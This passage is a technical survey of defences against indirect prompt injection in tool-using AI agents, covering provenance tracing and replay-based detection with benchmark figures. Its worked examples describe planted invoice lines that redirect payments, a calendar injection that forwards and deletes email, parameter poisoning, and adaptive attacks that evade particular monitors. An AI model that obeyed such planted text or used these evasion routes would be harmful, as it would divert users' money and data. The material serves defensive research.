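5. For any other argument, a language model guesses the source, and PACT assigns low trust if the model is unsure.

A genuine invoice from this supplier will probably mention account B too, so we can't tell whether the model copied B from the request or from the invoice. This doesn't matter under step 1, because the user named B, and that is enough to authorise it. Exact matching is less reliable for short values, since the "10" in "my last 10 invoices" could match an amount of 10 by accident.

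With correct tags supplied by hand, PACT made the right decision in all 17 scenarios of a diagnostic test. This mostly confirms that the software follows its own rule. The AgentDojo test, in which PACT inferred the tags and wrote its own 74 contracts, is more informative:

| Model | Benign utility, no defence | Benign utility, CaMeL | Benign utility, PACT | Attacker goals reached with no defence (of 27) |
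|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 20.6% | 11.3% | 18.6% | 2 |
| Qwen-plus | 60.8% | 29.9% | 45.4% | 3 |
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% | 3 |

The last column converts the published security percentages into counts. In the results table, PACT let no attack through on any model, but the text gives 96.3% for Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus, which would mean one successful attack on each. The undefended agents resisted at least 24 of the 27 attacker goals, which left PACT at most three to stop on each model. The test is therefore much weaker evidence for the claim of perfect security than for the claim that PACT preserves more utility than CaMeL.

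Much of PACT's benefit comes from setting rules according to each argument's role. On AgentDojo, requiring every argument to come from the user stopped all attacks, but the agent completed only 14.4% of tasks. Accepting outside data for every argument raised completion to 18.6%, the same as PACT in that comparison, but let more attacks through.

### A graph of the whole run

PACT does not check whether the agent had good reason to call the tool at all. If an injection makes the agent call a dangerous tool with arguments that are all trusted, the call still satisfies the contract. *AgentArmor* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a system from ByteDance, covers this case by tracing the choice of tool as well as its arguments. It treats the record of a run like a program and applies methods that engineers use to find bugs in code.

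Take their example of an agent that handles email. The user asks for messages from Alex. One of the messages contains an instruction to send Alex ten dollars, and the agent proposes the payment. AgentArmor then proceeds as follows:

1. It turns the run into a graph with separate nodes for the system prompt, the user's request, each tool output, each tool name and each argument.
2. A language model reads the earlier text and the agent's reasoning, and names the sources behind the new call. Here it draws an edge from the email to the tool name, and further edges from the email to the recipient and the amount.
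3. A registry adds effects that the record doesn't show. For instance, a command that copies a code repository also creates a folder, and that folder inherits the repository's labels.
4. Labels for integrity and confidentiality spread along the edges, with the usual join where a node has several sources.
5. A checker applies the rules. The email has low integrity, so the payment and its arguments do too, and AgentArmor stops the run.

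On AgentDojo, AgentArmor reduced the attack success rate from 41% to 3%, while benign utility fell only from 73% to 72%. CaMeL reached 0% attack success in the same comparison but completed 48% of the tasks. Benign utility is measured without attacks, so it doesn't reflect that AgentArmor aborts the whole run when it detects one, leaving the user's task unfinished. Against the attack family that worked best on an undefended GPT-4o, AgentArmor cut attack success from 48% to 2%, but utility under attack was only 28%.

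*Agent-Sentry* (2026) also builds a graph of sources. It is unrelated to Zhang and colleagues' AgentSentry, although Fan and colleagues cite it without the hyphen. Each edge in the graph runs from the user's request or an earlier tool call to a later call, and is labelled with the name of the argument it supplied. If a source identifier can't be resolved, the system treats the value as adversarial. It also counts how many consecutive untrusted retrievals fed a value, and treats two or more as a sign that an attacker's data has passed through intermediate steps to hide its origin. This is only a hint, because legitimate tasks produce the same pattern when, for example, an email names a file and the file contains the amount used in a later call.

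### Influence without copied text

An argument's wording may tell little about its source. A model can translate an instruction, or summarise it, and an instruction can also change which tool the agent calls without leaving a word in the arguments. NeuroTaint, the auditing tool in *Ghost in the Agent*, looks for these influences in the record of a finished run. For each consequential action it tries a sequence of tests, from cheap and exact to expensive and vague:

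1. It searches the arguments for a random marker that it attached to the source when the tool returned it.
2. It measures the longest common subsequence, meaning the longest string of characters that occurs in both texts in the same order, possibly with gaps. It divides this length by the length of the shorter text.
3. It compares meanings by converting both texts into vectors with a small language model and measuring the angle between them.
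4. It repeats the comparison with short passages of the source, because one planted paragraph barely changes the average meaning of a long web page.
5. If all of these fail, a language model compares the original history with a version in which neutral text replaces the source, and predicts whether the agent would still have made the call.

The last test can detect an implicit flow, such as the one in the conditional payment of 500 euros, but the judge's answer is only a prediction with a self-reported confidence score. NeuroTaint also replaces only one source at a time. If two documents each contain enough to cause the call, replacing either one alone does not prevent it, so the test may miss both.

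*Ghost in the Agent* reports results on 400 scenarios that its authors wrote, half of which contain an influence to find. NeuroTaint had a precision of 0.921 and a recall of 0.935, which works out to 187 of the 200 influences found and 16 false alarms. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.928, against 0.522 for FIDES. That gap is weak evidence that NeuroTaint is better, because FIDES is designed to block calls under a policy, while the benchmark tests the kinds of influence that NeuroTaint was designed to find. Wang and colleagues' survey, *From Agent Traces to Trust*, lists both NeuroTaint and Agent-Sentry as unrefereed preprints.

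Some harmful calls have no arguments to trace. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a software release page makes an agent register an attacker's login key, read emails, verify an account and then clear its working memory. The last call takes no parameters, so nothing in it links back to the page or to the stolen access. The paper's tool, which is used to investigate incidents afterwards, connects such calls through the agent's recorded reasoning, then marks those that depart from the user's request in their action, target or constraints. In logs that mixed attacks with 9,000 harmless background calls, it identified the step where the injection entered in 94.17% of cases. It needs the reasoning records, which some model providers hide, and it assumes that the agent's stated reasons are a usable guide to why it acted.

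### Influence and permission

In the 500-euro example, the invoice influenced the payment because the user wanted it to. A correct trace would report that influence, but a defence that blocked every call influenced by a tool output would prevent the agent from completing the task. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* makes the general point that a tool output can influence a decision without justifying it.

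*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) makes this the central distinction of its defence, SARA. Let $O_i$ be an earlier tool output, $c_t$ the proposed call, $U$ the user's request and $\mathcal{X}_{<t}$ the run so far. Then

$$\text{Induced}(c_t, O_i) \not\Rightarrow \text{Permitted}_U(c_t \mid \mathcal{X}_{<t}).$$

If the user asks the agent to send Alice the quarterly report, a search result may supply the file name to complete the task the user approved, but it must not add a second recipient.

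SARA applies this in two stages. First, a probe checks the tool output in isolation for text that prompts the agent to do something, without having to decide whether that text is malicious. If it finds any, the run changes from "clean" to "exposed", and SARA stores the suggested actions and values for the rest of the task. From then on, the user's request and earlier authorised steps must support the purpose, arguments and place in the sequence of any call with an outside effect.

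SARA's memory prevents an untrusted value from being accepted just because a legitimate tool call returns it. Suppose the agent searches past payments for account C, and the bank's reply repeats the number. A checker without this memory might then accept C because it now appears in the output of a legitimate call. SARA keeps the original mark on C, however often the number reappears. Across four main test settings on AgentDojo and AgentDyn (a benchmark whose tasks depend more on what the agent finds as it works), at most 0.63% of attacks succeeded against SARA.

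*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* also describes AuthGraph, which compares two graphs. AuthGraph builds the first from the user's request and the available tools, before any outside text arrives. This graph lists which tools may supply each sensitive argument. The second graph records where the arguments actually came from. In the invoice example, the first graph would require the recipient to come from the user's request, so an edge from the invoice to the recipient in the second graph would be a mismatch. The agent may extend the first graph at set points, but only with tools it already had permission to use.

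### Provenance that passes between agents

When several agents share a task, one of them may pass on a value without its provenance label, or with a false one. *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for agents connected through the Model Context Protocol. Its "decode-time provenance binding" attaches a label when a tool decodes hidden content, such as text concealed in an image, rather than when the model generates a call. The software layer between agents and tools signs each label with a key that the agents never receive, so if an agent alters a label, the signature no longer matches.

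A hijacked agent can still pass the signature check by attaching a genuine "trusted" label from a harmless configuration file to a call that the hidden text caused. The layer therefore keeps its own record of the untrusted content that has entered each agent's context, and blocks consequential calls from any context that contains such content. Yocam and colleagues tested 24 concealed payloads. All 24 succeeded without a defence, 62.5% got past each of two text filters, and none got past the full system. A simpler, unsigned labelling scheme also stopped all 24. It failed only when a compromised agent passed a forged label to a verifier elsewhere.

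This is a sound design for labels that have to travel, but it is less precise than tracing single arguments. The final check applies to the whole context, so it blocks too many legitimate actions, as the simplest labelled agent does. Legitimate tasks succeeded only 67% of the time until Yocam and colleagues added an audited procedure for clearing particular sources, which raised the figure to 100%. The record is also incomplete if an agent paraphrases the hidden text over a channel the layer doesn't control.

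### Parameter poisoning

In the dinner example from Wang and colleagues' survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, an attacker adds a false "correction" to the transaction record that makes the total look higher than it was. The agent calls the right tool and pays the right colleague, but it pays too much because it halves the false total.

*Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) defines parameter poisoning as an attack in which outside information influences an important argument even though its source has no authority to determine that fact for the current task. The poisoned text need not contain an instruction. In one of the paper's examples, the text of a review supports a certain location, but the defence blocks the call because a review has no authority to determine the location. The attack succeeds if the runtime executes a call containing the attacker's value.

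The hard case is an injection that contains no instruction, such as a false account number in an invoice's payment details. Purification, a common defence, removes the instruction-bearing parts of a tool output and keeps the facts the task needs. Even a perfect purifier would keep the false number, because it looks like one of those facts. Training a model to ignore instructions in documents doesn't help either, because the model is only reading a number, as the user asked.

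SARA may have the same gap. A run that contains only ordinary facts stays "clean", and SARA starts its full review of consequential calls only after the probe has found text that prompts an action. An invoice whose only flaw is a wrong number might never trigger that review. PACT checks the source of every argument, whether or not the text looks suspicious.

Whether the rule helps then depends on whether the value has a source other than the invoice. If the user named account B, a false account number in the invoice can't become the recipient. But a false amount can still get through, because the invoice is allowed to supply amounts. To stop it, the contract would have to require another source for the amount, such as a purchase order, or a person's approval above a set limit.

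### When the user lets the document decide

If the user writes only "pay this invoice", PACT has the same difficulty as FIDES. Its standard rule for a target blocks an honest invoice along with a forged one, and a looser rule allows both. Argument-level provenance alone cannot distinguish them, because an honest invoice and a forged one that arrive by the same route get identical tags, and a rule that depends only on tags must treat them the same way. Fan and colleagues use this reasoning against whole-call monitors, and it applies equally to individual arguments.

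PACT lets a trusted procedure issue a certificate for a value that has failed a check. Here, the procedure might look up the supplier in the company's payment register, which has authority over the account number, and confirm that the account matches. The certificate raises the value's trust for that role only, and the invoice remains on the list of sources. An attacker would then have to change the register as well as the invoice.

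Users can also let a file determine which tool the agent calls. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a file of notices from the landlord and follow the instructions in it. A tool choice that comes from the file is then legitimate, but an attacker's instructions in the file would have the same origin. Most of AgentArmor's failures involved this kind of delegation, which it has a setting to allow or forbid. Forbidding it caught more attacks but also blocked more legitimate tasks. With delegation allowed and GPT-4o as the agent, AgentArmor caught only 40% of the otherwise successful attacks in one family that places plain commands in the text.

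*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* excludes requests to carry out whatever a document says, because the user has given the document authority to decide. It still covers requests in which the user fixes the operation and the target and the document supplies the details. That boundary seems reasonable for a defence, but it leaves product designers to make vague requests specific. For example, an interface could turn "deal with this email" into a specific operation and a named recipient, which a rule on tool-call arguments could then enforce.

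### When a model judges the source

Most of these systems use a language model somewhere in the judgement:

| System | How it judges sources | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| PACT | Matching and fixed rules; a model for unclear arguments outside the sensitive roles | Before the call |
| AgentArmor | A model names the sources of each tool choice and argument | Before the call |
| SARA | A model-based probe marks text that prompts actions | Before the call |
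| NeuroTaint | Text matching and vectors, then a model as judge | After the run |
| AgentTracer | The agent's recorded reasoning | After an incident |
| Decode-time binding | Ordinary code, for the context as a whole | Before the call |

PACT's formal guarantee is that an untrusted source cannot determine a sensitive argument if the contracts are correct and the tags never overstate trust. When a model or heuristic produces the tags, the theorem still holds but no longer describes the deployed system, because those tags can overstate trust. On 20 real tools, PACT's automatic pipeline assigned the right role to 87.1% of arguments and the right provenance to 77.4%. Many of the errors only block legitimate calls. The dangerous errors give a value too much trust, and Fan and colleagues identify excessive trust in tool outputs as the most important remaining failure.

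An injection could also try to persuade AgentArmor's model that the user was responsible for what the planted text caused, because the model has to read that text to trace its effects. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the model's reasoning make attacks possible. RTBAS is safer in this respect because it hides whatever its screener marks as irrelevant before the agent acts. The argument tracers hide nothing from the agent, so it reads the invoice, and if they wrongly attribute account C to the user, the payment goes through.

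PACT limits this risk by not letting a model decide where a recipient or command came from, but that protection depends on the contract giving the argument the right role. In a simulation, mislabelling 10% of roles at random left security at 94.5%. When Fan and colleagues labelled every target as content, security fell to 40%. People can check the roles for a few payment and email tools by hand, and this need not take long. In a seven-day trial with 15 tools, setting up all the contracts took 75 minutes, and PACT then blocked all 13 attacks and none of the 267 harmless calls.

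## Re-running a step to see what caused the proposed action

NeuroTaint's last test has a language model predict whether the agent would still have made a call if neutral text had replaced the call's source. A runtime that saves its state can test this directly. At step 4 of the longer invoice run, the runtime holds back the transfer to account C, restores the saved context, removes the planted line and has the same model choose the next action again. If the model proposes a transfer to B, the planted line determined the recipient.

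In replay, the runtime re-runs a step using the stored tool outputs and never executes the resulting calls, so no money moves during the test. Most forms of replay need no access to the model's internals, which suits companies that use a model through an API. Unlike AgentTracer, replay doesn't rely on the agent's stated reasons. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) warns that a hijacked model can invent a justification for whatever the attacker wanted.

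The hard part is choosing what to change. If the runtime removed the whole invoice, the agent would have no amount and could not pay anybody, so an honest transfer to B would disappear along with the transfer to C. The test has to separate the facts in the invoice from its influence on what the agent decides to do. Four defences attempt this in different ways:

| Defence | What it changes | Sign of an attack |
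|---|---|---|
| MELON | Replaces the user's request with a neutral prompt | The same tool call appears anyway |
| CausalArmor | Removes the request, then each tool output in turn | A tool output supports the call more than the request does |
| AttriGuard | Rewrites all tool outputs in weaker language | The call disappears |
| AgentSentry | Replaces the request, removes suspected instructions, or does both | The call disappears without the instructions, or the results of several steps form a suspicious pattern |

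### MELON hides the user's request

Once an injection has taken over, the user's request hardly matters any more. If $u$ is the request, $A$ the agent's past actions, $O$ the tool outputs and $a$ the next action, then in a hijacked run

$$P(a \mid u, A, O) \approx P(a \mid O),$$

whereas in an honest run the left side is much larger. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, test for this with a second, masked run alongside the real one. The masked run replaces the request with a neutral prompt that normally requires no tools. It also drops the agent's past actions and puts all the tool outputs so far into one block, because the model might otherwise continue the earlier pattern of calls. Any tool call that the model still proposes probably comes from an instruction in the tool outputs.

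MELON stores the masked run's call in a cache rather than raising an alarm at that point. Many injections fail to hijack the real agent, and stopping the run for each of them would interrupt the user's task for no benefit. MELON then compares every call the real agent proposes with every call in the cache. It converts both calls into vectors and raises an alarm if their similarity exceeds a threshold.

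The cache lets the method detect delayed attacks. In the invoice run, the masked model has no payment task and no reason to look up the supplier, so it may propose the transfer to C as soon as it has read the invoice. The real agent proposes the transfer only at step 4. Comparing the two runs step by step would miss the match, but the cache keeps the masked model's earlier call available for comparison at step 4.

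In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Zhu and colleagues combined MELON with a defence that adds text to the prompt, and measured an attack success rate of 0.32% and utility of 68.72%. However, MELON's comparison cannot distinguish an instruction the user wanted the agent to follow from one that an attacker planted. If a legitimate invoice contains the line "please transfer 120 euros to account B", the masked model might propose that transfer, and the user's own payment would then match a cached call. The neutral prompt makes such a match less likely.

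### CausalArmor removes one piece at a time

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, measure how much each part of the context supports the proposed call. Their system runs only when the agent proposes a consequential action. For a call $Y$ in a context $C$, the support from a part $X$ is the drop in the call's log-probability when the runtime removes that part:

$$\Delta_X(Y; C) = \log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X)$$

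CausalArmor calculates this for the user's request and for every untrusted tool output, then divides by the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) in the call so that long and short calls are comparable. It flags any tool output whose support exceeds the request's support minus a margin $\tau$, which is zero by default.

Some invented numbers show how this works for the invoice. Each proposed transfer is ten tokens long:

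| Context given to the scoring model | Log-probability of a transfer to B | Log-probability of a transfer to C |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −4 | −4 |
| Without the user's request | −24 | −5 |
| Without the invoice | −14 | −24 |

For the transfer to B, the request has a support of 20/10 = 2.0 and the invoice has 10/10 = 1.0. The invoice matters because it supplies the amount, but the request matters more, so the payment goes through. For the transfer to C, the request has a support of 0.1 and the invoice has 2.0, so CausalArmor flags the invoice.

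CausalArmor scores the proposed action again under changed conditions rather than generating a new one. This requires access to probabilities that many commercial APIs do not provide, so CausalArmor uses a small open model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, to score actions proposed by the much larger model that runs the agent. This works only if both models react to the same parts of the context. Kim and colleagues tried several scoring models with an agent based on Gemini 3 Pro, and found that those above 12 billion parameters gave nearly perfect protection. They recommend keeping the choice of scoring model secret, because an attacker who knows it can optimise an injection against it offline.

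With CausalArmor, 0.29% of attacks succeeded, averaged over the models and attacks tested. In a harder test called DoomArena, a second language model followed the conversation and adapted the injections it placed in a shop's product catalogue. CausalArmor reduced attack success in that test from 88.87% to 3.65%, while benign utility fell only from 73.57% to 70.96%.

The paper also derives an upper bound on the chance that an attack succeeds within $T$ steps:

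$$\Pr(\text{success}) \le T \cdot |\mathcal{Y}_{\text{mal}}| \cdot e^{-(\beta + \gamma)}$$

Here $\mathcal{Y}_{\text{mal}}$ is the set of malicious actions, $\beta$ measures how strongly the model favours the right action once the untrusted text is removed, and $\gamma$ measures how much more the cleaned text supports the right action than a malicious one. The bound gives little information about detection, because it assumes that $\gamma$ is positive at every step. An injection that CausalArmor fails to flag stays in the context and can violate that assumption.

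Like NeuroTaint, CausalArmor can miss an instruction planted in two emails, because it removes only one email at a time. Kim and colleagues accept that an attacker could in theory spread influence across many sources. They think this is difficult in practice because instructions in ordinary language tend to concentrate influence, and they suggest testing groups of sources together.

### AttriGuard weakens the tool outputs

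AttriGuard changes all the tool outputs at once but tries to keep the facts in them. A language model rewrites each output in up to three ways:

1. It turns structured data, which can resemble a ready-made tool call, into ordinary sentences.
2. It turns direct address into a third-person report. "You should send the money to account C" becomes "The text states that the money should go to account C."
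3. It weakens claims of necessity, so a payment that was "required to complete this task" becomes one that the text claims is relevant.

The main tests used the first two. The runtime then gives the same model the user's request, the agent's past actions unchanged, and the rewritten outputs. If the replay could choose its own earlier steps, small differences in planning would add up, and a call might be missing only because the two runs had planned differently.

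AttriGuard checks each proposed call separately. A call passes if the replay contains a call to the same tool with identical arguments, and fails if the replay never calls that tool. If only the arguments differ, another language model judges whether the call still fits the user's request. In the invoice run, the replay should propose a transfer to B, so the judge has to reject the transfer to C rather than treat it as a harmless variation. AttriGuard blocks calls that fail and returns a warning to the agent.

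He et al. would like to measure the change in the call's log-probability, which is almost the same quantity that CausalArmor defines. Their models' APIs do not return probabilities, so they simply test whether the call reappears. Rewriting all the outputs together also helps with duplicated instructions, because it weakens the copy in the second email along with the one in the first.

Letting the agent work directly from the rewritten outputs would avoid the extra run, but with GPT-4.1-mini this reduced benign utility from 70.59% to 61.76%, because rewriting also damages details the agent needs. In AttriGuard, the damage affects only the comparison, because the real agent still reads the original text.

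With AttriGuard, four fixed attacks on AgentDojo had a success rate of 0%, and benign utility fell by about 3%. In a further test by He and colleagues, an automated attacker could adapt to the defence, with 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. It succeeded in 4 cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash (6.56%) and 6 on Llama 3.3 70B (9.84%), compared with 50 against MELON on Gemini. Every success against AttriGuard involved making the agent open a certain web page. The attacker only had to mention that more information was available there, which made opening the page look like a sensible part of the user's task.

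The teams that built the defences reported these results themselves. Zhang and colleagues later tested all three defences in the same set-up and measured higher attack success rates.

### AgentSentry's four replay conditions

Zhang and colleagues built AgentSentry, a defence that combines changes to the request and the tool content. A revised version of their paper is due to appear at the security conference NDSS in 2027. After each tool return, the runtime saves the request, the tool content being tested and the rest of the context separately so that it can make the two changes.

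It can replace the request with a fixed prompt, called the probe, which tells the model to check whether the tool content tries to direct the agent. If so, the model must quote the exact words and name the action they call for. A fact or an ordinary procedure does not count as such an attempt merely because it mentions a possible action.

The runtime can also purify the tool content by finding the quoted words in the stored text and removing them. This needs no further model call, but it can remove only what the probe has found.

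The two changes together give four conditions. The last column is an invented illustration of what a hijacked agent might propose at step 4 of the invoice run:

| Condition | User's part | Tool content | Proposed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Request | As returned | Transfer to C |
| Masked | Probe | As returned | Transfer to C |
| Masked and purified | Probe | Purified | None |
| Original and purified | Request | Purified | Transfer to B |

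AgentSentry compares actions by their tools and arguments. It ignores capitalization, extra spaces and the order of arguments, but every value must match, so transfers of 120 euros to B and to C are different actions. It compares the accompanying text only if neither action includes a tool call. This method is stricter than MELON's similarity threshold and doesn't need AttriGuard's judge, but it also treats an email with a slightly reworded body as a new action.

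Let $p_{\text{cond}}(a)$ be the share of replays in a condition that reproduce action $a$. The published tests used one deterministic replay per condition, so this share is 0 or 1. If $a$ is the agent's pending action and $m$ the action that the probe reported, the four scores are

$$S^U = p_{\text{orig}}(a) - p_{\text{mask}}(a), \qquad S^M = p_{\text{mask}}(m) - p_{\text{mask,pur}}(m),$$

$$S^L = p_{\text{orig}}(a) - p_{\text{orig,pur}}(a), \qquad S^R = p_{\text{orig,pur}}(a) - p_{\text{mask,pur}}(a).$$

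$S^L$, the most direct test, equals 1 if the pending action disappears when the suspected instructions are removed but the user's request is kept. $S^M$ equals 1 if the action reported by the probe also disappears, which confirms that the quoted words call for an action. $S^U$ equals 1 if the pending action disappears when the probe replaces the user's request. $S^R$ repeats that comparison on purified content and is used only for later analysis. In the invoice illustration, $S^L = S^M = 1$ and $S^U = S^R = 0$.

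### Three ways to raise the alarm

AgentSentry raises an alarm after a tool return if at least one of three tests succeeds.

The immediate test requires both $S^L > 0$, meaning the pending action depends on the suspected instructions, and $S^M > 0$, meaning the probe confirms that those instructions call for an action. The second condition helps because $S^L$ can also rise by accident, for instance when the model words an email slightly differently in the replay.

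The trend test covers the last three tool returns. It fits a straight line to the three values of $S^U$ and another to the three values of $S^M$, with slopes $\beta^U$ and $\beta^M$, and calculates a risk:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\max(-\beta^U, 0) + \max(\beta^M, 0)\big)$$

The risk grows if the user's request loses influence or the suspected instructions gain it. An alarm requires $R \ge 0.25$ and, because a request can lose influence for harmless reasons, at least one positive $S^M$ among the same three returns.

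The delayed match compares the pending action with actions that the probe reported after the previous three tool returns. AgentSentry stores such an action only if it is consequential and disappeared after purification, and raises an alarm if the agent later proposes the same action. This resembles MELON's cache but requires an exact match.

If the probe reports no action after a tool return, the comparisons are impossible and AgentSentry sets $S^U$, $S^M$ and $S^L$ to zero.

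### The calendar attack, step by step

Zhang and colleagues published the scores for their calendar attack, in which planted text tells the agent to read, forward and delete email while it adds a lunch event:

| Tool return | Pending action | $S^U$ | $S^M$ | $S^R$ | $S^L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up a contact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Create the lunch event | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Open the unread email | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

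The probe finds the planted instructions after the first return, so $S^M$ is 1 from the start. The agent is about to look up a contact, and it proposes the same lookup when the instructions are removed, so $S^L$ is 0 and the lookup goes ahead. The same happens with the lunch event. After the third return, the agent proposes to open the unread email, but it doesn't propose this when the content is purified. Both parts of the immediate test now succeed, so AgentSentry withholds the action and removes the instructions, and the agent finishes the user's task.

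AgentSentry intervened only when an action depended on the instructions. A filter that reacted when the instructions first appeared would have intervened two steps earlier. The trend test did not contribute to the decision, because $S^U$ and $S^M$ stayed at 1 throughout, so the slopes and the risk were 0.

The third value of $S^U$ shows only that the model did not propose exactly this call when given the probe. It does not show that the user's request still supported the pending action, which the attacker caused. $S^U$ is thus a poor guide to what the user wanted, and the alarm came from the comparison that left the request in place.

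### A trend alarm by hand

Suppose $S^U$ is 1, 1 and 0 after three tool returns. The positions 1, 2 and 3 have a mean of 2, and the scores have a mean of 2/3. The slope of the fitted line is

$$\beta^U = \frac{(1-2)(1-\tfrac{2}{3}) + (2-2)(1-\tfrac{2}{3}) + (3-2)(0-\tfrac{2}{3})}{(1-2)^2 + (2-2)^2 + (3-2)^2} = \frac{-1}{2} = -0.5.$$

If $S^M$ does not rise, the risk is $R = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 + 0) = 0.25$, which just meets the threshold. The alarm still needs evidence from the tool content, so it goes off if $S^M$ was 1 after any of the three returns, and not otherwise.

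For three equally spaced points, the formula simplifies to $(v_3 - v_1)/2$, where $v_1$ and $v_3$ are the first and last scores. The middle score has no effect on the slope, so with scores of 0 and 1, the trend test only compares the latest return with the one two returns earlier.

Using zeros for missing comparisons also complicates the trend test. In a published travel case, the agent compares hotels in Paris and London, and a hotel review contains an instruction to recommend a particular hotel in the answer. The probe detects this instruction after the fourth tool return. The two previous returns contained nothing suspicious, so $S^M$ is 0, 0 and 1, which gives a slope of 0.5 and a risk of 0.25. The trend test raises an alarm even though the pending action, a lookup of London reviews, does not depend on the planted text.

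The early alarm was useful here. The attacker wanted a recommendation in the final answer rather than a tool call, and once the planted text was removed, the agent gave the correct total of 720 without the recommendation. But there had been no gradual change. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that once the three-step window is full, the trend test also fires the first time the probe finds instructions that purification can neutralise. In that case, it works more like an ordinary injection detector than a test of what caused an action.

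The formula can also produce an alarm when suspicion falls. If the probe finds instructions after the first two tool returns but not after the third, $S^U$ and $S^M$ can both take the values 1, 1 and 0. The risk is then 0.25 and the window contains positive evidence, so the alarm goes off just after the tool content has become harmless.

### Taking AgentSentry apart

Zhang and colleagues measured what each part contributes by removing one at a time. They used the model Qwen3-Max and the 560 attack cases in AgentDojo's Workspace suite, all with an attack text that poses as an important message from the user:

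| Version | Attack success rate | Successful attacks | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0% | 0 | 92.32% |
| Without purification | 22.50% | 126 | 58.21% |
| Probe replaced by a paraphrase | 21.07% | 118 | 58.93% |
| Probe replaced by deleting tool instructions | 19.82% | 111 | 60.36% |
| Without the immediate test | 19.64% | 110 | 60.71% |
| Without the trend test | 1.96% | 11 | 89.82% |
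| Without the delayed match | 1.07% | 6 | 91.43% |

The third column converts the published percentages into counts. Without purification, the original and purified conditions are identical, so no alarm can go off and the agent is about as vulnerable as with no defence. The 126 successful attacks in that row are a reasonable baseline for the other rows.

The immediate test stops most of the attacks. When Zhang and colleagues removed it and kept the other two tests, 110 attacks still succeeded, so the trend test and the delayed match together stopped only about 16 of the 126. When they removed only the trend test, 11 attacks succeeded. On short tasks, a simpler version without the temporal part would therefore give most of the protection, with a very low attack success rate instead of zero observed successes.

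This fits AgentDojo, where most injections affect the next action and a single comparison can expose them. The ablation also covers only one model, one suite and one attack family, and it does not show how many of the 11 attacks involved a gradual change rather than a first sighting like the one in the travel case. The trend test matters far more on longer runs, especially when the final call looks normal.

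In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared AgentSentry with a version that purified the content whenever the probe detected an instruction, without testing whether the pending action depended on it. Similar numbers of attacks got through, but the simpler version intervened in 21 of 36 harmless runs, against 6 of 36 for AgentSentry. The harmless runs closely resembled the attacks, so both intervention rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. The scores mainly prevent unnecessary interventions, while the security comes from the probe and purification.

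### Legitimate actions that depend on a document

If the user writes only "pay this invoice", a legitimate payment depends on the invoice for both the account and the amount. MELON's masked model may propose the same payment, and CausalArmor may attribute the call more to the invoice than to the short request. Either result could cause a false alarm. AttriGuard and AgentSentry should handle this case better because they try to change only the text that directs the agent. The account number stays in the context, so the agent still proposes the payment when the step is re-run.

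Re-running the step also misses a forged account number, because both runs contain the same false fact and so agree. Zhang and colleagues built attacks aimed at particular parts of AgentSentry, and 19 of them worked on an undefended agent. Only two of those also got past AgentSentry, and both supplied a false recipient as plain information. Replay can show that an action does not depend on a planted instruction, but it can't show that the facts behind the action are true. A rule on the source of each argument, as in PACT, protects better against false facts.

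Tasks that hand the decision to a document, such as the one with the landlord's notices, are harder still. He et al. treat such cases as outside AttriGuard's scope. For this and related reasons, they removed 4 user tasks and 62 attack cases from their AgentDojo tests. They kept requests in which a document only chooses between options set by the user. Suppose an email should go to Alice if a web page is in English and to Bob otherwise. An attacker who wants the email to go to Carol still has to add an instruction, which replay can detect. But an attacker who only wants to switch the email from Alice to Bob can change the page's language without adding an instruction. AgentSentry has a related problem, because its purification step can remove a procedure that a legitimate task requires.

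Long tasks are another source of false alarms, because every legitimate call must pass its own test. If each test had an independent 1% chance of wrongly stopping a legitimate call, a task with 18 calls would have about a 17% chance of at least one false alarm. This may explain AttriGuard's weakest result, a loss of roughly 20% in benign utility for Llama 3.3 70B on AgentDojo's Travel suite, where tasks can take that many calls. The AttriGuard paper attributes the loss to the model choosing calls inconsistently over long runs.

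### When the probe misses the instruction

AgentSentry's selectivity depends on the probe. If the probe doesn't quote the planted line, the purified invoice is identical to the original, $S^L$ and $S^M$ are zero, and the transfer to C goes through unless the line has already produced a delayed match or a trend. In the ablations, replacing the probe's prompt with a weaker one raised the attack success rate almost to the level without purification. Finding only part of the instruction may not be enough, since 6 of 19 attacks got through in the targeted test when Zhang and colleagues cut each quoted passage in half, up from 2 of 19.

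A separate trial tested AgentSentry on OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. AgentSentry raised an alarm in 113 of 120 attacked tasks and in 2 of 60 harmless ones. In four of the seven attacked tasks it missed, the probe produced no passage that the runtime could find in the tool content. Two others stayed below the alarm criterion, and in the last, the model's output varied between runs.

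The probe is also a language model that reads the attacker's text, so an attacker can try to write instructions that the agent follows but the probe misses. Three such attempts in the targeted tests failed because the undefended agent also ignored wording indirect enough to avoid the probe. This is encouraging, but three attempts are too few to rely on, particularly against an attacker who can keep trying.

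CausalArmor and AttriGuard avoid this dependence because they remove or rewrite whole tool outputs without having to find the instruction. But they also change more of the legitimate content and have more opportunities to mistake a legitimate action for an attack. All the defences that replay with the agent's earlier steps in place can also miss an instruction that has already influenced those steps. If the agent has written "pay account C" in its notes, removing the line from the invoice doesn't change the notes, and the replay may propose the same transfer again. Zhang and colleagues list such traces outside the purified content among AgentSentry's practical limits.

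## Monitoring the whole run for signs no single step shows

A monitor can look for signs of an attack in the existing record of the run instead of replaying a step. *AgentTrust* (2026), which presents a system for checking tool calls, notes that most production guardrails judge each call alone. It found no earlier detector that recognises a dangerous sequence of calls while the agent is still carrying it out.

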